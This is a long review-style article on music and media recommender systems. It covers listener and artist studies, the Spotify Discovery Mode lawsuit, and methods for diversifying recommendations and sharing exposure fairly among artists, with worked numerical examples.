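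Listeners can play less new music than an algorithm offers and still get as much as they say they want. For example, a listener who wants 30% new music may be offered 50% and play 30%. Her behaviour contradicts her stated preference only if she plays less than 30%, and even then she may be rejecting the particular songs rather than novelty in general. The new artists that algorithms offer may come from a narrow musical range, as Shakespeare and colleagues found, so a listener who wants a different style might reasonably skip a new artist who sounds like her old favourites.

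In *Familiarizing with Music*, Deezer users who reported more interest in unfamiliar music also discovered more of it. They rated their interest in unfamiliar styles from 1 to 5 in a survey that Deezer sent by email. To measure discovery, the researchers grouped songs that tended to appear on the same user-made playlists. They used each person's first six months of listening to identify the groups that person already knew, then counted the new groups they tried in the following week.

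This is compatible with the gap that Shakespeare and Roth found. Suppose three listeners say they want 20%, 40% and 60% new music but actually play 5%, 15% and 25%. All three overstate their appetite for novelty, but ranking them by their answers still gives the right order. A service could use such answers to decide who should get more unfamiliar music, without taking the percentages literally.

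The researchers also found that people usually enter an unfamiliar area of music through songs that are more popular and less typical of it, then move on to less popular and more typical ones. A hit may therefore help someone explore a new genre, even though recommending it adds to popularity bias. However, popular songs are easier to come across, so the pattern may partly reflect availability rather than preference. Listeners may also already know a style from the radio even if it is new to their Deezer account.

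Both findings depend on who answers surveys. People who reply to an email about their musical tastes are probably more interested in music than most users, and they may find it more flattering to call themselves adventurous.

### What listeners know about the system

Porcaro and Monaldi (2025), in *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music*, interviewed 21 Italians aged 20 to 48. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies, and required only that they be adult Italian citizens. Each interview began with one broad question and lasted 17 minutes on average. The researchers then looked for emotionally significant words that tended to occur together and interpreted the patterns.

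Listeners often used music platforms out of routine, had little critical understanding of how recommendations worked, and felt detached from the process. Some welcomed recommendations similar to what they already knew, and one said algorithms were very useful for finding bands like the three or four they already listened to. A researcher measuring diversity might count the same recommendations as a sign of narrowing.

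The participants noticed differences in language and nationality, and often contrasted Italian music with an English-American standard. They were less aware of how platforms represent women and men. The opening question may have contributed to this, because it was about "the Italian music scene" and did not mention gender. It also included the statement that many studies highlight the influence of recommendations on listening preferences, which may have encouraged participants to talk about that influence. Porcaro and Monaldi present their findings as exploratory and do not generalise them to all Italian listeners.

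Listeners can't reliably say what an algorithm has done if they don't know when it is choosing for them. A listener may blame the algorithm for a dull playlist that an editor made, or believe she found a band on her own when a recommendation led her to it. Such accounts are better evidence of how the service feels to use than of how it has changed people's listening.

People who know more about the system do not necessarily reject it. For *An algorithmic event*, Annabell and Rasmussen (2026) held five creative workshops with university students about Spotify Wrapped, the annual summary of listening that Spotify encourages users to share. The students were well aware of the commercial and algorithmic forces behind streaming. Their reactions ranged from celebrating personalisation to criticising data collection, and they had contradictory views about how Spotify classifies people and music.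 They also felt that Wrapped captured only part of who they were. University students may be more used to analysing media than other listeners.

### What artists call fair

Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021), in *What is fair?*, interviewed nine artists between December 2019 and March 2020, four from Uruguay, four from Spain and one from Cuba. The researchers chose them to vary in musical style, popularity, location, age and gender, although only two were women. Dinnissen and Bauer (2023), in *Amplifying Artists’ Voices*, asked similar questions in the Netherlands in early 2022. They found artists through managers, social media and personal contacts, and held 14 interviews with 17 people.

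These artists cared about how services present them, as well as how a system divides attention among artists, which is what formal definitions of fair exposure address. One complained that his profile put ten-year-old songs above his latest album, and that the automatic "radio" station based on his band included artists whose ideology he rejects. Many wanted to choose which of their songs a service promotes, and to know why it recommends some music and not other music. A Dutch artist described "just trying random things" without knowing what worked.

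New artists can get caught in the feedback loop. One woman in the Spanish-language study said that a service won't recommend songs that few people have played, so few people hear them until someone pays for promotion. Several Dutch artists focused more on staff-made playlists than on algorithms, because a place on certain playlists almost guaranteed thousands of plays and led to algorithmic recommendations later. However, they found the playlist editors very hard to reach.

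The two groups agreed on some questions and differed on others.

| Issue | Ferraro and colleagues (9 artists) | Dinnissen and Bauer (14 interviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Less popular music | All wanted services to recommend it | Most wanted services to recommend more of it |
| Gender | All wanted services to promote women to reach a balance | 7 for intervention, 5 against, 2 undecided |
| Local music | 3 for quotas; 5 unsure about quotas but in favour of promotion | 6 for more local music, 4 for a more global approach, 4 undecided |
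| Listeners' musical tastes | Services should not influence them | Services should encourage people to leave their bubbles |

Even artists who favoured less popular music disagreed about how far recommenders should go in promoting it. Some of the Dutch artists said that not all music is worth recommending, and others said that many listeners only want famous acts. Among the Spanish-speaking artists, three said that someone with a large catalogue should get more recommendations than someone with one album, four said they should not, and two were undecided.

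The Dutch artists who opposed intervention on gender generally argued that an artist's gender should not affect recommendations. Supporters replied that reproducing current listening would widen the gender gap, because girls would see fewer artists like themselves and be less likely to start making music. One woman opposed intervention and several men supported it, so the disagreement did not simply follow gender.

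In the earlier study, Ferraro and colleagues report that all nine artists raised the under-representation of women in response to a question that did not mention gender. This unanimity is less certain than it appears. Their published question about whether services should influence listeners gives gender as an example, and their count of interview passages by topic shows none about gender balance for one of the artists.

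Some artists questioned what counts as local music. One Uruguayan artist suggested favouring artists within a certain distance of the listener, because music near the Brazilian border is more Brazilian than Uruguayan. The Cuban artist proposed reversing the normal quota, so that large markets would have to include music from small ones. Some Dutch artists worried that a sudden increase in local music would put listeners off.

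The two studies' findings differ most on whether systems should influence listeners' tastes, perhaps partly because the questions were worded differently. Ferraro and colleagues asked whether systems should reproduce existing listening patterns or try to change them. Dinnissen and Bauer asked whether and how recommenders should make listening more varied, which sounds less intrusive. The Dutch artists also set limits. One suggested keeping 80% of recommendations close to a listener's habits and using the other 20% for something else. Others wanted sliders or filters so listeners could decide for themselves, much as they could with the knob Negroponte imagined in 1995.

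Small samples can reveal concerns that researchers had not thought of, but they are weak evidence of how common those concerns are. Even if 28% of artists disagreed with a view, all nine artists in a random sample would agree with it about one time in twenty. These samples were not random, and Dinnissen and Bauer acknowledge that volunteers may differ from other artists and may say what they think the interviewer wants to hear. Artists also have an interest in the outcome, and Ferraro and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when it favoured them.

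Most of the Dutch artists also believed that streaming had made listeners more passive and their tastes less diverse. That belief is weak evidence about listeners, because artists mainly see play counts and audience statistics from the services, not how any individual's listening has changed.

### Discovery Mode

Complaints about paying for promotion have become more prominent because of Spotify's Discovery Mode, which lets labels and artists accept a lower royalty in return for more visibility in recommendations. Critics compare it to payola, the practice of paying radio stations to play a song.

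Artists might join even if it leaves them worse off. For example, suppose two equally good artists compete for 1,000 plays at one cent per play, and joining cuts an artist's pay per play by 30%. If only one joins, that artist gets 750 of the plays.

| | First artist earns | Second artist earns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither joins | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Only the first joins | $5.25 | $2.50 |
| Both join | $3.50 | $3.50 |

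Each artist earns more by joining, whatever the other does. But if both join, the promotion cancels out and both earn less than if neither had joined. The numbers are invented, and artists could still gain if promotion increased total plays. Spotify says Discovery Mode is transparent and that independent musicians use it widely, according to AllHipHop's *Spotify Denies Payola Allegations In New Class Action*. The example shows why wide use alone would not prove that musicians benefit.

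The main lawsuit came from a listener, Genevieve Capolongo, a Spotify subscriber in New York who sued in November 2025. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in 'payola' lawsuit* reports that she said she preferred music outside the mainstream, but Spotify recommended Drake, Zach Bryan and Justin Bieber. She argued that Spotify sells its recommendations as personalised while hiding commercial incentives, and asked the court to make Spotify disclose when paid promotion influences what it recommends. Music Business Worldwide reported when she filed the lawsuit that Spotify called it "nonsense".

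Artists and listeners may mean different things by transparency. An artist who joins Discovery Mode knows about the exchange, but a listener also needs to know which of the songs she hears are part of it.

On 30 April 2026, Judge John G. Koeltl sent Capolongo's dispute to individual arbitration because she had accepted Spotify's terms of use. He dismissed the class claims with prejudice, so she cannot bring them again, and paused the court case until the arbitration ends. He did not decide whether Spotify had misled anyone. Levine's *Spotify Payola Class Action* (2026) reports that, as of 21 July 2026, there was no settlement and no payment for other subscribers, despite online posts promising them $500. The IP Press' *Capolongo v. Spotify and Platform-Controlled Dispute Design* argues that the ruling may matter more than the original allegation, because the court upheld a system Spotify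 had designed to handle complaints about itself.

A separate investigation could still produce more evidence. On 22 April 2026, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton demanded information from Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Amazon Music and YouTube Music about possible undisclosed payments for visibility, according to Mondaq's *Texas Attorney General Targets Music Streaming Payola*. The investigation alone does not show that any of these companies broke the law.

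### Telling paid promotion from learned bias

Paid promotion and popularity bias can produce similar recommendations for different reasons. Suppose a system estimates that a listener has a 50% chance of finishing song A and a 45% chance of finishing song B. If the estimate for A is too high because the system has more data on hits, the error is a learned bias. If the estimates are accurate but the service raises B's score by 20% because B's label accepted a lower royalty, B moves ahead of A, 54 to 50. Better predictions would not remove this paid influence.

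Capolongo's recommendations alone cannot show whether Discovery Mode was responsible. Many algorithms in the tests on recorded data recommended too much popular music without payment, and Spotify's editors may also have chosen some of the songs. To isolate the effect of Discovery Mode, Spotify could turn it off for randomly chosen listeners and compare their recommendations with everyone else's. Outside researchers would at least need to know which songs were enrolled and when.

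If mostly obscure artists accept the lower royalty, paid promotion could shift exposure from stars towards them while reducing what they earn per play. The recommender can also learn a bias towards promoted songs from the extra plays they receive, so a song may keep some of its advantage after the promotion ends.

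## Methods that widen recommendations, and how they performed

A service can raise a song's score to make a list more varied, just as it can raise one because a label has accepted a lower royalty. This is one of several ways to widen recommendations, which address different causes of narrowness. Re-ranking changes a list after a model has scored the songs. Exploration and reweighting change what the model learns, and user controls let listeners say what they want. Some of these methods have rarely been tested live. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025) reviewed 53 papers on one popular type of re-ranking and found only one that tested it on a real service.

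### Choosing songs that differ from one another

A list can be repetitive because the system scores each song separately. If a listener loves disco, ten near-identical disco tracks may all get high scores, although the tenth adds little once she has the other nine. Maximal marginal relevance addresses this by building the list one song at a time. At each step it adds the song with the highest value of:

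λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × greatest similarity to any song already chosen

The designer sets λ between 0 and 1, and a higher value puts more weight on relevance. Suppose the list already contains one song. Song B has a relevance of 0.85 and a similarity of 0.9 to that song, while song C has a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.1.

| | Song B | Song C | Next song |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | −0.025 | 0.25 | C |
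| λ = 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.53 | B |

The choice switches from C to B when λ passes about 0.76. The formula compares songs only with the rest of the list, so it does not ensure they are new to the listener. Someone who already plays metal, baroque and reggae could get a varied list made up entirely of those three genres.

A determinantal point process scores whole sets of songs instead of adding them one by one. It represents each song as an arrow whose length is the song's relevance and whose direction reflects its content. The probability of choosing a set is proportional to the square of the volume that its arrows span, which is large when the arrows are long and point in different directions. For two songs with relevance *q*₁ and *q*₂ and similarity *s*, this is:

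*q*₁² *q*₂² (1 − *s*²)

In the example above, both possible pairs include the song already chosen, so its relevance cancels out of the comparison. Song B contributes 0.85² × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.137 and song C contributes 0.6² × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.356, so the pair with C is about 2.6 times as likely. *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation* (2022) describes the two-item case more simply, as relevance minus similarity.

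Sampling from a determinantal point process is random, so a user who refreshes the page gets a different list. Some services search for the single best set instead, so a new user always starts with the same set. Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025), in *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*, chose random sampling partly to collect data on a wider range of items.

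### Matching the mix in a listener's history

Calibration addresses a different problem, in which a listener's main taste crowds out her smaller ones. If she plays 70% rock and 30% jazz, each rock song may be a slightly safer choice than each jazz song, and a system that always makes the safer choice will recommend nothing but rock. Calibration tries to restore the 70:30 mix. Most researchers measure the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

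divergence = Σ *p* ln(*p* / *q*)

*p* is a genre's share of the history and *q* is its share of the list. If the history is 70% rock and 30% jazz and the list is 90% rock and 10% jazz, the divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.154. It is zero when the two mixes match.

The re-ranker then looks for the list with the highest value of (1 − λ) × total relevance − λ × divergence. A higher λ puts more weight on calibration. Suppose λ is 0.5, the list has nine rock songs and one jazz song, and each swap of a rock song for a jazz song lowers total relevance by 0.05. The first swap lowers the divergence from 0.154 to 0.028, which outweighs the loss in relevance. The second would lower it by only another 0.028, which doesn't, so the re-ranker stops at eight rock songs and two jazz songs. A calibrated list can therefore still under-represent a listener's smaller interests.

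The formula divides by zero if the list contains no jazz. The usual solution is to blend a little of the history, often 1%, into the list's shares before calculating. An all-rock list then has a divergence of about 1.13, more than seven times the value for a list with one jazz song in ten. The measure therefore penalises leaving a genre out far more than under-representing it.

Corrêa da Silva and Jannach note that calibration can make recommendations less varied for someone whose history contains only one genre, and that old preferences may no longer matter. If a service has spent a year recommending rock to someone who would have enjoyed more jazz, calibration will treat the resulting mix as their taste.

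A person's average mix of content may also differ from what they want at a particular moment. Feijer, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*, studied the balance of music, podcasts and audiobooks on Spotify's Home page. Past use was heavily skewed towards music, and people's preferences could vary with the time of day, the day of the week and the device. They replaced the historical average with a system that learned which mix worked best in each context. In an online test, this increased engagement with the page, particularly with less-used types of content such as podcasts.

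### Matching each person's taste for hits

Researchers have also applied calibration to popularity. *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) argued that a system should match each user's interest in popular items, and proposed a re-ranking method to do so. The method divides the catalogue into a few popularity levels, so it cannot detect a mismatch within a level.

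*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the full range of popularity in a person's recommendations with that in their history. For example, if 80% of the recommendations have fewer than 500 plays, 80% of the items in the history should too. The overall mismatch score is the average of the squared differences at several such points.

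The SPREE method adjusts a trained neural network while it is making recommendations. The researchers first give the network artificial histories made up entirely of popular or niche items. The average difference in the network's internal activity between the two types of history shows how it represents popularity. SPREE then estimates whether each user's recommendations are too popular or too obscure and shifts the network's activity in the opposite direction. It makes a larger shift when the estimated mismatch is larger.

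Schirmer and colleagues tested SPREE on recorded data about films, beers and places people visited in Tokyo. With the strongest adjustment that reduced accuracy by no more than 10%, the mismatch score fell by 4% to 16% across four datasets. When they instead pushed every user's recommendations away from popular items, the score more than doubled on two of them.

This happened partly because, on three of the four datasets, the unadjusted system recommended less popular items than people usually chose. Many algorithms in the music tests recommended more popular items than people usually chose, so a service needs to measure the direction of its own bias before correcting it. Most of the researchers worked at Amazon Music, but none of the datasets covered music.

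SPREE also left the average popularity of recommendations almost unchanged. It gave more hits to people who like hits and fewer to people who don't, so little-known creators as a group would gain little exposure. Helping them would require a rule for dividing exposure among artists.

### Correcting what the system learns

Re-ranking does not correct the model's mistakes. If few people have come across a song, the model may underestimate its appeal, and a re-ranker that relies on the model's score will repeat the error. Inverse-propensity weighting addresses this by giving more weight to plays of songs that listeners were unlikely to come across.

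In an earlier example, a listener would enjoy two songs equally but had a 50% chance of coming across the famous one and a 1% chance for the obscure one. Among 1,000 such listeners, the famous song would get about 500 plays and the obscure one about 10. Dividing each count by the chance of coming across that song gives 1,000 for both, which correctly shows that they are equally appealing.

The correction is sensitive to chance and to errors. If 14 people happen to find the obscure song instead of 10, its corrected count rises to 1,400. If the true chance of finding it is 2% but the service assumes 1%, the corrected count is twice what it should be. Reweighting reduced homogenisation in the preliminary simulations by Chaney and colleagues, but a real service has to estimate these chances, including for songs people hear about elsewhere. The method also cannot help a song that nobody has come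 across, because it has no plays to reweight.

Exploration addresses that gap by showing people items whose appeal is uncertain. One approach ranks each item by a random draw from its range of plausible scores instead of by its best estimate, which concentrates exploration on the items with the most uncertain estimates. Suppose a system estimates that a viewer has a 60% chance of finishing a popular video, with a margin of uncertainty (one standard deviation) of 2 points. For a new video, the estimate is 50%, with a margin of 15 points. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the new video ranks above the popular one about a quarter of the time. If more data confirm the 50% estimate and narrow its margin to 2 points, the new video will almost never rank above the popular one.

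*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a six-week test of this method on a short-video platform with billions of users. People responded positively to 1.25% more distinct topics, and the number of satisfied daily users rose. The researchers, all from Google, estimated satisfaction with a model that predicts survey answers.

Su and colleagues also explain why ordinary experiments can miss the benefits of exploration. If exploration among half of the users uncovers an excellent new video, the system will soon recommend it to the other half too. The two groups then look alike, although both have benefited. They therefore divided the videos as well as the users, so that each group could see only its own share of the catalogue.

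In the exploration group, the system reserved places for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had enough positive responses, it lost its reserved place and competed with the rest. Over three months, about 50% more videos in this group passed each of the thresholds of 10,000, one million and 10 million further positive responses. Exploration therefore found future hits as well as videos with small audiences.

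Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks to test whether users benefit from a larger choice of successful videos. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. This supports exploration only indirectly, because losing existing videos may matter more than gaining the same number of new ones. They acknowledge that the benefit may level off as the catalogue grows.

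### Letting users set the level of variety

All these methods require the service to guess how much variety a person wants. This can change from one occasion to the next, and a person's history won't always show it. User controls address this uncertainty by letting people set the amount themselves. For example, a service could turn the λ in maximal marginal relevance into a slider.

*Exploration on Demand* (2025) describes a recommender with an exploration setting that users can turn on. It groups similar items, then draws more recommendations from groups the user has rarely used. In one test on recorded data, exploration reduced the average similarity of items in a list from 0.34 to 0.28 and raised a measure of unexpectedness from 0.66 to 0.71. Maximal marginal relevance, another method, also made lists more varied but did not make them as unexpected. The paper presents the setting as an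 addition to an existing recommender, not as an accurate recommender on its own.

*Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) cites earlier research in which people's short-term satisfaction varied with the amount of exploration. This is a reason to let people choose how much they explore, but many will never change the default. On X, for example, only about a quarter of users had chosen the chronological feed. The people who most need variety may be the least likely to ask for it, if they don't know what they are missing.

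### Whether variety costs engagement

In the podcast experiment, personalisation increased streaming but narrowed what listeners streamed, which Holtz and colleagues call an "engagement-diversity trade-off". Live tests of more varied recommendations have produced mixed results, so this trade-off does not mean that more variety will always reduce engagement.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that widening recommendations had a large drawback on pass Culture, a French government app that gives young people credit to spend on books, cinema, concerts and other cultural activities. The app's recommender first picks 1,000 items that suit the user. In a ten-day experiment on about 400,000 users, the researchers added a determinantal point process that chose 60 varied items from the 1,000. One version selected items for both variety and how well they suited the user, and the other for variety alone.

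Each recommendation received a score out of 6.5 for how much it differed from the user's past activities. A new category, such as theatre for someone who had only booked films, earned the most points.

| | Click rate | Average novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| No variety filter | 0.54% | 3.13 |
| Variety and personal relevance | 0.34% | 3.51 |
| Variety only | 0.29% | 3.59 |

The version of the filter that considered relevance reduced clicks by 37%, from 5.4 to 3.4 per 1,000 recommendations, and raised the novelty score by 12%, from 3.13 to 3.51. If the items people clicked were as novel as those they saw, the total novelty of clicked items (clicks × novelty score) fell by about 29%, from 16.9 to 11.9 per 1,000 recommendations. The filter may therefore have worked against the aim of broadening people's cultural lives, because people have to click on new activities to benefit from them.

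However, this was a strong intervention, which had reduced a measure of relevance by 24% in an earlier test on recorded data. The app also sorted its final recommendations by popularity, so the filter may have reduced clicks partly by removing popular items before that step. The comparison between the two filters suggests that a gentler approach would work better, because taking account of relevance raised clicks by 17% and lowered the novelty score by only about 2%.

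Calibrating for popularity seems to have had fewer drawbacks. Klimashevskaia and colleagues tested it for several months on a film streaming platform, the only live test in the review by Corrêa da Silva and Jannach. The calibrated system promoted less popular titles without reducing the click rate. The result depends on where a service draws the line between popular and unpopular titles, because some cutoffs change the recommendations too little to affect users' behaviour.

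According to Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, Ungruh and colleagues asked 40 Spotify users to add recommended songs to their playlists. Recommending more or less popular songs influenced which songs people chose but did not significantly affect their satisfaction. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest effect on satisfaction.

### A trial on German public television

A different algorithm may also improve both engagement and variety. *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint* (Hauck, Huber and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of recommendations in a two-week trial with 109,318 users of the German public broadcaster ARD's video platform. Three groups got personalised recommendations. Each used a different algorithm, either a neural network, a matrix-factorisation method (ALS) or ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to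 those a person has watched. The other two groups got random videos or selections from a fixed list made by editors.

| | Click rate | Average share of video watched | Catalogue recommended | Variety within lists | Recommendations from the most popular 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.95% | 36.8% | 100% | 0.71 | 44.5% |
| Editors' list | 1.20% | 32.7% | 3.6% | 0.64 | 98.0% |
| Neural network | 3.60% | 44.7% | 74.4% | 0.60 | 84.2% |
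| ALS | 3.60% | 45.3% | 70.4% | 0.62 | 80.8% |
| ItemKNN | 3.87% | 49.7% | 78.6% | 0.59 | 79.4% |

ItemKNN, the simplest of the personalised methods, recommended the widest range of the catalogue and relied least on the most popular titles. People also watched a larger share of the videos they started when ItemKNN recommended them. Its click rate was higher than those of the other personalised methods, but the difference was not statistically significant. In some tests on Last.fm data, ItemKNN's recommendations were close in popularity to the music users usually listened to.

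However, ItemKNN's individual lists were slightly less varied than those of any other method. It may therefore suit a broadcaster that wants its whole catalogue to reach an audience better than one that wants each viewer to see a wider mix. The editors' list never changed, so the trial does not show how they would perform if they updated their selections.

In tests on recorded data before the trial, the neural network had been the most accurate. A service that relied on those tests would have chosen the neural network, which performed no better on clicks, performed worse on viewing and took 16 times as long to train.

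### Why the best list may already be varied

Whether variety makes a list of recommendations worse also depends on how a service values the list. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) considers a viewer who wants a romance 70% of the time and an action film 30% of the time. Films in the genre she wants have randomly varying value to her, and films in the other genre have none. If a service chooses the list with the highest total expected value, it will recommend only romances. But if she can watch only one film, the list's value to her is the value of the best film on it.

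In the paper's model, the values of films in the right genre follow an exponential distribution. If their average value is 1, the expected value of the best of *k* such films is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*, so each extra film in a genre adds less than the one before. For a list of ten films:

| List | Expected value of all ten films combined | Expected value of the best film |
|---|---|---|
| 10 romances | 7.0 | 2.050 |
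| 7 romances, 3 action films | 5.8 | 2.365 |

The mixed list scores 17% lower when the service adds up all ten values, but 15% higher for someone who watches only one film. No other list of ten scores higher on that second measure, so in this case calibration doesn't make the recommendations worse for that viewer. The result applies better to a home screen, where a listener picks one album, than to a playlist she hears from start to finish, where every song matters.

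A more sophisticated ranking method can also reduce the conflict between satisfaction and diversity. *Sequential Modelling with Applications to Music Recommendation, Fact-Checking, and Speed Reading* (2021) compares four methods for a music streaming platform, all designed to maximise user satisfaction. A reinforcement learning system best balanced satisfaction with diversity, which was measured by both the music's popularity and its difference from the listener's usual taste.

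### When a more varied list leaves consumption unchanged

Even if making a list more varied does little harm, people may not consume anything different. In *The Effects of Diversity in Algorithmic Recommendations on Digital Content Consumption*, Chen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this on a large music-streaming service that also recommends videos. They randomly assigned users to the standard video recommender or one that recommended more diverse videos. Across all users, the diverse version did not make viewing more varied, and it slightly reduced the number of days on which people clicked.

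The results were better for active users, who account for most of the viewing. Among them, each 1% increase in the diversity of recommendations led to a 0.55% increase in the diversity of what they watched, with no change in how much they watched. The researchers link this to better predictions. A service has more data on active users, so the unfamiliar videos it recommends to them are more likely to be ones they enjoy and less like random guesses.

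Suppose a viewer gets ten recommendations from two familiar categories and watches four. The service then replaces five of the ten with videos from new categories. If none of the new videos appeals to her, she might still watch four of the five remaining familiar ones, in which case her recommendations are more varied but her viewing is unchanged. If only three of those five interest her, she watches less. Her viewing broadens only if she watches at least one of the new videos.

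A service that measures only the diversity of its recommendations would count all three outcomes as successes. If it measures only average consumption, it may abandon a system that works well for active users. But giving extra variety only to active users would not help new or occasional users, whose tastes the service may first need to explore.

### When an intervention retrains the algorithm

An intervention can also change later recommendations through the feedback loop. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a Chinese short-video platform's campaign to discourage late-night use. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos reminding viewers to sleep. For a randomly chosen group of viewers, the platform raised the videos' ranking scores between 1am and 5am until each viewer had received one. The researchers compared 100,000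 people in this group with 100,000 others.

The campaign had the opposite effect. Late-night use rose by 14.75% while it ran, and total use rose by 2.18%. Eight weeks after it ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. These averages include everyone in the treatment group, although only 18.5% of them received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the other group.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated some people's interest in celebrity content and, because it rarely showed them such videos, had little data to correct the error. The campaign supplied that data, and the system then recommended more entertainment that suited them. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations was 3.9% higher than in the comparison group, while music's was 1% lower and books' 2.4% lower. Categories that often appeared alongside celebrity content tended to gain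 the most.

The random assignment shows that the campaign increased use, but the reason is less certain. The reminders may have worked like advertisements for celebrity entertainment. To test this, the researchers separated what the system recommended from how likely people were to watch it, and found that both had changed. People watched a larger share of the recommended videos in almost every category, which could mean that the recommendations suited them better or that they had become keener to watch. The extra late-night viewing may also have given the system more data about what keeps people awake.

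The campaign aimed to reduce use rather than increase variety, but the same process could help or hinder attempts to broaden recommendations. If a rock fan enjoys a jazz song that a service adds to her list, the system may recommend more jazz. If she skips it, the system may stop recommending jazz too soon, as in Knight's model. A brief campaign for variety could then leave her with narrower recommendations than before. To detect this, a service would have to keep comparing the two groups' recommendations for weeks after the campaign ended.

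## Fairness constraints for artists and creators

A more varied list does not guarantee that any particular artist gets heard. An artist's exposure depends on how often she appears in recommendations and how high she is ranked, because people pay most attention to the first few items. Researchers have proposed rules for dividing exposure among artists, and algorithms that follow these rules while keeping recommendations as relevant as possible, where relevance is the system's estimate of the chance that a listener will like a song.

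### How ranking magnifies small differences

Researchers often assume that a place in a list gets attention in proportion to 1/log₂(1 + rank). The first four places then have weights of 1, 0.631, 0.5 and 0.431, which add up to 2.562. Suppose men made two songs with relevance scores of 0.81 and 0.80, and women made two with scores of 0.79 and 0.78. If the system ranks the songs by relevance, the men's songs get (1 + 0.631) / 2.562 = 64% of the attention, although they have only 51% of the total relevance.

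In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) use an example with job applicants to question whether a tiny advantage in relevance should earn much more exposure. They also point out that, by most standard measures, ranking by relevance serves users best. A fairer order will therefore usually be less useful to them, though only slightly when the relevance scores are close.

The size of the gap depends on how quickly attention falls down the ranking. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) tested a steeper pattern, in which each place gets half the attention of the one above. The men's songs would then get 80% of the exposure.

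### Rules for dividing exposure

The simplest rule is equal exposure by group, under which the average song by a woman gets as much exposure as the average song by a man, whatever their relevance. Another rule makes exposure proportional to relevance. If one group's songs are 1.5 times as relevant on average, they get 1.5 times as much exposure on average. Singh and Joachims also describe a rule that makes clicks (plays, for music) proportional to relevance.

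These rules can conflict. Suppose two songs by men each have a relevance of 0.6, two songs by women each have a relevance of 0.4, and listeners play every song they notice and like.

| | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of plays | Total plays compared with ranking by relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by relevance | 36% | 28% | – |
| Exposure proportional to relevance | 40% | 31% | −1% |
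| Equal exposure | 50% | 40% | −5% |

The women's songs have 40% of the total relevance. Proportional exposure gives them 40% of the exposure but only 31% of the plays, because listeners like a smaller share of the women's songs they notice than of the other songs they notice. To get 40% of the plays, the women's songs need half of the exposure. The service therefore has to decide whether fairness applies to exposure or to plays, and artists usually earn money from plays.

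A third approach guarantees every artist a minimum amount of exposure. *FairRec* (Patro, Biswas and colleagues, 2020) bases the guarantee on the maximin share, which here means the largest amount that a service could give to every artist at once. If 1,000 listeners get ten recommendations each and the catalogue has 400 artists, the share is 25 showings per artist. Guaranteeing the full share would use up every recommendation, so relevance could affect which listeners see an artist but not how many. A service could guarantee a fraction of the share instead. With 20,000 artists, there would be too few recommendations to show each artist once and the share would be zero, so a large music service would have to apply the guarantee over many more recommendation lists.

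A guaranteed minimum level of exposure can also conflict with proportional exposure. In the example above, proportional exposure gives each song by a woman 20% of the total, which would break a rule guaranteeing every song at least 22%.

Other rules apply to the whole catalogue. *Target aware aggregate diversification in recommendation*, by Abdollahpouri, Anderton and colleagues, most of whom worked at Spotify, lets the platform choose what percentage of recommendations should go to popular, moderately popular and obscure items. The algorithm tries to meet those targets while departing as little as possible from users' preferences. *Fast solution to the fair ranking problem using the Sinkhorn algorithm* (2024) maximises the product of the benefits to all items instead of setting fixed targets. Under that rule, raising an obscure song from 10 plays to 20 counts for as much as raising a hit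 from 1,000 to 2,000.

### Finding the best fair list

A single list often cannot satisfy a fairness rule. With four songs, the most even split puts one group in first and fourth place and the other in second and third, which still gives the first group 56% of the exposure. Singh and Joachims therefore allow the order to vary at random. Their algorithm chooses *Pᵢⱼ*, the probability that song *i* appears in place *j*, to maximise:

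Σ *uᵢ Pᵢⱼ vⱼ*

Here *uᵢ* is the song's relevance and *vⱼ* is the weight of the place. Each song must appear somewhere and each place must hold one song, so the probabilities for each song add up to 1, as do those for each place. The fairness rule is another equation, such as one requiring the two groups to have the same average exposure. All of these expressions are linear in the unknown probabilities, so this is a linear programming problem, which standard software can solve efficiently.

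For the four songs with scores from 0.81 to 0.78, one of the best solutions under equal exposure is:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Expected exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man's song (0.81) | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.815 |
| Man's song (0.80) | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.465 |
| Woman's song (0.79) | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.815 |
| Woman's song (0.78) | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.465 |

A second step, called the Birkhoff-von Neumann decomposition, turns the probabilities into lists. In this example, the service could show half its listeners the songs in the order man, woman, man, woman, and the other half in the order woman, man, woman, man. The total that the algorithm maximises falls by only 0.3%.

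The table also shows a weakness of group rules. The two men's songs differ in relevance by 0.01, yet one gets 75% more exposure. Singh and Joachims acknowledge this problem and note that a service could treat every artist as a separate group.

Giving groups equal exposure reduces a ranking's usefulness more when the groups differ more in relevance. In one test with six job applicants, whose relevance fell by 0.01 from one to the next, equal exposure for men and women made the list 0.4% less useful. If the women's relevance had been close to zero, the same rule would have put an irrelevant applicant in roughly every second place.

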